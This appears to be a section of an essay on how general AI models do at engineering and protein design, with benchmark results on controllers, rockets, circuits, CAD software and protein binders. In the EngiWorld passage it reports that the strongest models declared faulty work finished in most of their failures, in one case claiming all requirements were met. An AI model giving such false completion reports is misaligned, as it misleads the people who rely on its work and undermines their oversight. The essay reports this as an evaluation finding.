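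Combining separate expert systems also fails to produce general capability, for reasons that Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves gave, and Cyc's failure makes it very doubtful that anyone could fill the gaps by hand. Neither that failure nor the Dreyfuses' argument about rules applies to a single system that learns many jobs. Its abilities might add up to general capability if learning some jobs makes others easier to learn, which researchers can measure.

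## General-purpose models on engineering design tasks

Adding more rules about disk drives would never have enabled R1 to design an elevator. A general-purpose language model will attempt either job, given different instructions. Since 2025, researchers have tested such models on circuits, machine parts, rockets and proteins. The best results beat the human baseline on a few tasks, but the models' performance is still very uneven, and most of the tests have no human baseline.

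### EngDesign

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 design tasks in nine fields. One example is designing a controller that keeps a stirred tank at the right temperature. Many different controllers would work, so there is no single correct answer to compare with. A program extracts the design from the model's answer, simulates it, and measures properties such as how far the temperature overshoots. A design passes only if it meets every requirement, though it can earn partial credit on a scale of 0 to 100.

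OpenAI's o3 did best, passing 34 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 30 percent of the time, but its strengths were quite different:

| Field | Tasks | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robotics | 10 | 63% | 57% |
| Computer architecture | 5 | 40% | 0% |
| Control | 18 | 35% | 33% |
| Structures | 13 | 31% | 50% |
| Mechanical systems | 7 | 24% | 0% |
| Digital hardware | 17 | 21% | 44% |
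| Analogue chips | 5 | 0% | 0% |

All twelve models that Guo and colleagues tested failed every analogue chip task.

On 71 of the tasks, four models could also see the simulation results and revise their designs. After ten rounds, o3 had solved almost 60 percent of them. If each round had given it an independent 34 percent chance, it would have solved about 98 percent. So o3 probably couldn't solve many of the tasks even with the simulation results.

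These models are now old. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) reports that a system built on GPT-5.2 averaged 70.6 out of 100 on EngDesign's core tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 55.4 in another setup. An average score includes partial credit, so we can't compare it directly with o3's pass rate. The system's averages for individual fields still ranged from 20 to 100.

Every EngDesign task comes with a reference design that passes, so every task can be solved. But no engineers took the test, and it isn't obvious which engineers should, because a specialist in analogue chips would probably do well on five tasks and badly on most of the others.

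### Rockets

Simonds (2025), in *LLMs for Engineering*, did include a human baseline. The designer chooses a motor, dimensions, materials, fins and parachutes, and a simulator called RocketPy flies the rocket. In the first task the rocket should reach 3,048 m (10,000 feet), and the score is

score = 50A + 10S + 10D + 15C + 15L

where each letter is a number from 0 to 1. A measures how close the rocket gets to the target altitude, S is 1 if it stays in one piece, and D, C and L reward low drift, low cost and a gentle landing. In the second task, most of the points are for landing near a target about 5.7 km away.

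Simonds also trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on these two tasks by reinforcement learning. These were the best scores:

| Designer | Altitude | Landing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best model without rocket training | 75.73 (Claude 3.7) | 71.78 (o1) |
| Human | 76.57 | 91.60 |
| Trained model | 79.98 | 95.6 |

The trained model outperformed "human experts", according to the paper's abstract, but it was compared with only one person, who had several years' experience of university rocket competitions and made ten attempts at each task. The model needed about 3,000 simulated rockets to overtake this person, so its best score is the best of thousands. Luck doesn't explain the whole result, though. By the end of training, the model averaged about 94 on the landing task, higher than the person's best score, and about 76 on the altitude task, roughly equal to the person's best.

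The 3.4-point lead on altitude may also reflect cheaper parts more than better flight. Replacing a $520 motor with a $180 one adds 5.1 points if the rocket flies equally well. Simonds chose the scoring weights by judgement, and somewhat different weights could have put the human first.

The results without training are more informative about general capability. Claude 3.7's first altitude design scored 63 and the person's scored 44, so the model started with useful knowledge. But the person reached 76.57 by the fifth attempt, while Claude had not reached that score after 30. The trained model overcame this weakness by specializing in rockets, and Chollet would count its 3,000 trials as experience. Simonds plausibly argues that a program without a language model's knowledge would have needed far more trials, but didn't train one for comparison.

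### AlphaEvolve and chip circuits

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses a language model to improve computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two parts. In each cycle, the language model changes some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, which the user normally supplies, scores the results. NASA's evolved antennas came from a similar cycle, but the changes were random, whereas a language model can suggest changes that would make sense to a programmer.

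AlphaEvolve's uses include simplifying circuits for AI chips, according to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026). As an invented example, suppose a circuit adds two whole numbers from 0 to 15. The sum is at most 30, which fits in five binary digits, so if the circuit carries eight, AlphaEvolve could propose removing three. The evaluator can check that the answers are still right for all 256 pairs of inputs, then measure how much smaller the circuit is. Two 32-digit binary numbers would have about 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, far too many to try, so the evaluator would need a mathematical proof or have to rely on a sample.

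The human baseline here is the circuit that AlphaEvolve starts from. Beating it is an improvement if the circuit is in use, but engineers may not have bothered to remove three digits that used few resources. Ordinary chip-design software also removes redundant logic, so a strong test would compare AlphaEvolve with that software too. AlphaEvolve has no overall score like EngDesign's, because each application has its own measure.

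*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls AlphaEvolve more of a "generalist" than AlphaTensor, an earlier program for a single mathematical problem. AlphaEvolve could also be called more general than AlphaChip, which only places blocks on chips. But its generality is limited to problems where an automatic evaluator can reliably identify a better answer. For example, given tower prices and clearance rules, AlphaEvolve could shorten a power line, but it couldn't decide how much protecting a wetland should matter when choosing the route.

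### Working with engineers' software

Real engineering jobs usually involve several programs. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as agents that could operate software and react to the results. The full benchmark has 1,301 tasks in 26 professional programs, and the models attempted 306 of the tasks. Software then checked the finished files by measuring them.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first with 44.7 out of 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 38.6. Only 6 of 168 attempts succeeded when a task required passing work from one program to another. This is partly because errors compound across stages. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on about half of the single-program tasks, so it would complete a job with three such stages about one time in eight if errors were independent. It succeeded on 2 of 24 attempts at the multi-program tasks, or one in twelve.

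Moving work between programs also caused trouble, and in one case a drawing lost its scale. Gao and colleagues gave the models four of these jobs in two versions. All 28 attempts failed when the programs and their order were fixed, but 13 of 28 succeeded when the models could choose their own software and only the final design counted. An engineering firm might care more about the fixed version, since its other staff have to open the intermediate files.

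In most of their failures, the two strongest models declared faulty work finished. This happened in 87 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 74 percent of Claude Opus 5's. In one run, a model cut a channel from the wrong face of a part. In another, a model gave a mounting hole a role that didn't match the original circuit board, and reported that it had met all the requirements.

Two other studies cover narrower tasks. *SimuVerity* (2026) tested six agents on building models in Simulink, a program for simulating systems such as controllers, and the best scored 42.86 out of 100. In *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026), language models designed mechanical parts and checked them with stress analysis. Gemini 3 Flash had an 84 percent success rate in that analysis, compared with 76 percent for the more expensive Gemini 3 Pro. Each design round cost 2 to 20 cents.

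Neither EngDesign nor EngiWorld has a category for power systems, so their scores say little about how well a general model could spot towers.

### Proteins

A protein is a chain of chemical units called amino acids, and their sequence largely determines the shape the chain folds into. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body, so a common first step in developing a drug is to design a small protein that binds to a chosen target. Specialised AI models have made such proteins much easier to design in recent years.

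In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general models can do part of this work with only reasoning and ordinary code. The main laboratory test had four steps:

1. GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated a shape to fit a marked spot on the target.
2. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, proposed amino-acid sequences for the shape.
3. Other specialised models predicted how the sequences would fold, which helped the team choose candidates.
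4. OpenAI's partner Onava made the proteins and measured whether they bound.

Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 of them (10.9 percent) bound. All five targets had at least one success, but Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that IL-17A had 18 of the 35 and TrkA had only one.

It is hard to tell whether 10.9 percent is good. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model for protein shapes, reported higher rates, but the rate depends heavily on how strictly a team filters its designs before testing them. Suppose a team uses a filter to rank 1,000 designs, and 30 of the top 100 would bind, as would 44 of the top 400. The team would report a rate of 30 percent if it tested the top 100 and 11 percent if it tested the top 400. A cleaner comparison would use the same filter and laboratory for shapes from GPT-6.2 and RFdiffusion.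 In computer tests, GPT-6.2's designs scored slightly below RFdiffusion's.

Because SolubleMPNN supplied the sequences, this experiment mainly tested GPT-6.2's shapes. Other experiments tested its sequences. When it wrote new sequences for known binders, 75 of 88 bound to one target, but only 8 of 59 bound to another. For three new shapes, 14 of 107 sequences bound. GPT-6.2 also redesigned the part of six small antibodies that binds the target, and 128 of 182 versions still bound. This is easier than starting from scratch, since the original antibodies already worked.

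Computer tests show the same unevenness. The figures come from Infobae and IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*:

| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialised model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building a protein around a required feature | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting where a small molecule attaches | about 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
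| Predicting a whole structure from its sequence (1 is perfect) | 0.38 | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

An unreleased OpenAI model produced most of the general model's results in this table, though GPT-6.2 did the third task.

UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect language models are partly reproducing protein data from their training. OpenAI has some evidence against this. For one new shape, GPT-6.2 proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. Memorised data could still have helped with other tasks, especially those involving well-known proteins. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI* reports that Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects specialised models to keep an advantage on most individual tasks.

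### Claude as the operator of specialised programs

Anthropic instead used its general models to run the specialised ones. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, installed public protein-design programs, selected binding sites on each target, and returned 30 ranked designs per target. People chose the targets and paid for the computing, but made none of the design decisions. Two outside laboratories then tested the designs without knowing which model had produced them or how it had ranked them.

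Of 1,320 protein designs, 354 (27 percent) bound to their targets, and at least one design bound to 14 of the 15 targets with usable measurements. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) puts the typical rate at 10 to 15 percent. Mythos Preview reached 35 percent when it worked on one target at a time, compared with 27 percent when it handled 14 at once. However, the single-target work also had a larger computing budget, $10,000 per target instead of about $3,600, and the two sets of targets differed slightly.

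The best human baseline comes from an open competition to design binders for a protein called RBX1. Nine of the 245 entries bound, while 28 of Claude's 90 designs did. Anyone could enter, so the average entry is a weak baseline, but Claude's best design also bound about 11 times as tightly as the winning entry when a laboratory measured both together. Claude's reading material included reports and results from earlier competitions, an advantage the entrants lacked. We also don't know how much computing the winner used.

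This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's 10.9 percent that a machine can match specialists at the whole job, but weaker evidence that a language model can design a protein itself, because SolubleMPNN generated the sequences for 1,133 of the designs. Claude mostly did what a human specialist does with the same programs, including deciding which ones to trust. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that designs by Mythos 5.1, a newer model with access to similar tools, bound ten times as tightly as the best competition entries on three targets.

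### What people have to supply

Early expert systems could call other programs too, but only where their rules or stored plans called for it. Claude chose among ten programs for generating shapes and wrote the code that connected them. A general model also starts with engineering knowledge from its training text, but people still have to supply something for each new task, and the amount varies a lot:

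| Test | What people supplied for the task |
| --- | --- |
| EngDesign | a description averaging 779 tokens, or roughly 600 words |
| AlphaEvolve | instructions, a starting program and an evaluator |
| Trained rocket model | a simulator, a scoring formula and about 3,000 trials |
| Claude's protein designs | 16,000 words of instructions, reading material and computing time |

The 16,000 words of instructions are the closest equivalent here to a knowledge base. About a third explain how specialists design binders, and the rest cover project management, such as pacing the budget and checking results before reporting them. Anthropic revised the management instructions over several test runs, much as McDermott corrected R1. But the instructions as a whole are in ordinary English, covered 16 targets, and left the choice of binding site to Claude.

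*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) shows that much of the remaining work is writing an evaluator that can tell good code from bad, which a programmer has to provide. Specialists have to explain how to check the job rather than how to do it, which is what an expert system required. Checking is often easier, but people can still forget conditions, as Digital's experts did with R1. Simonds had to add a rule that a rocket's body must be wider than its motor after early tests produced impossible designs.

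A general model can be harder to correct than an expert system. When R1 made a mistake, McDermott could usually find the rule responsible. Guo and colleagues attributed about 30 percent of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to missing or faulty engineering knowledge, but no one can edit a single fact in either model as easily as a rule in R1. Developers can change the instructions, add a check or retrain the model, but each change may affect how it performs other tasks.

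### How uneven the models are

General models can do a much wider range of tasks than any expert system. One model can write a controller, design a protein and operate a drawing program, and new models are often better than earlier ones at many such tasks at once.

But the ranking of the models still changes from task to task. *SciDesignBench* (2026), with 520 design tasks, found that no model family led everywhere, and the older GPT-4o came first in one area of biology. On Frontier-Eng, a set of 47 optimisation tasks from Einsia, GPT-5.4 was the most reliable of eight models, but its average rank was 3.54. In EngiWorld, no model scored above 12.5 on computer-aided manufacturing.

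In the Claude protein study, Mythos Preview was the stronger model overall, but it failed completely on TNFα, a target that has defeated several expert groups, while Opus 4.8 succeeded. Anthropic doesn't know why. Neither model produced a design that clearly bound another target, maltose-binding protein, in 90 attempts. Engineers' abilities are uneven too, but their job titles and experience give a fair idea of what they can do. A general model has no such label, so a company would have to test it on the company's own kind of work.

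### Whether a test score predicts service

Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *Engineering Index* with a score of 73, but the index combines design with engineering knowledge, coding and other work. A model could do well on it and still produce unusable drawings, so a buyer may not be able to judge a model's design ability from the overall score.

In *SimuVerity*, the agents delivered a file in 84 percent of attempts. The file ran in 69 percent, but it met the basic engineering requirements in only 48 percent. A test that checked only whether the agents delivered a file, or whether it ran, would have made them look much better. Two of the designs' lowest scores were for working across a range of operating conditions and for recovering from disturbances, which matter a great deal once a machine is in use.

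Simulators are more reliable for some measurements than for others. RocketPy's predictions of maximum altitude were within 2 percent of several real flights, which is accurate enough to tell a good rocket from a bad one. But the trained model's best simulated landing was 12 m from a target 5.7 km away, an error of 0.2 percent. Real wind would probably shift the landing point by more than that, so the result doesn't mean a real rocket would land within 12 m.

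Laboratories have measured how well computer scores predict protein binding. In Claude's campaigns, 49 percent of the top-ranked designs bound, compared with 27 percent of all designs, so a high rank made binding more likely but far from certain. In 2025 OpenAI described computer tests of protein models as "often of limited value", because better scores may not make a model more useful in practice.

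Binding is also only an early test of a drug, because a protein can attach to its target without changing what the target does, or attach to other things as well. Most of the designs here have not been through the further experiments needed to check for these problems. EngDesign, EngiWorld and the rocket study stop even earlier, at the simulator or the finished file. None of them has records comparable to the problem forms that Digital's plants filed on R1.
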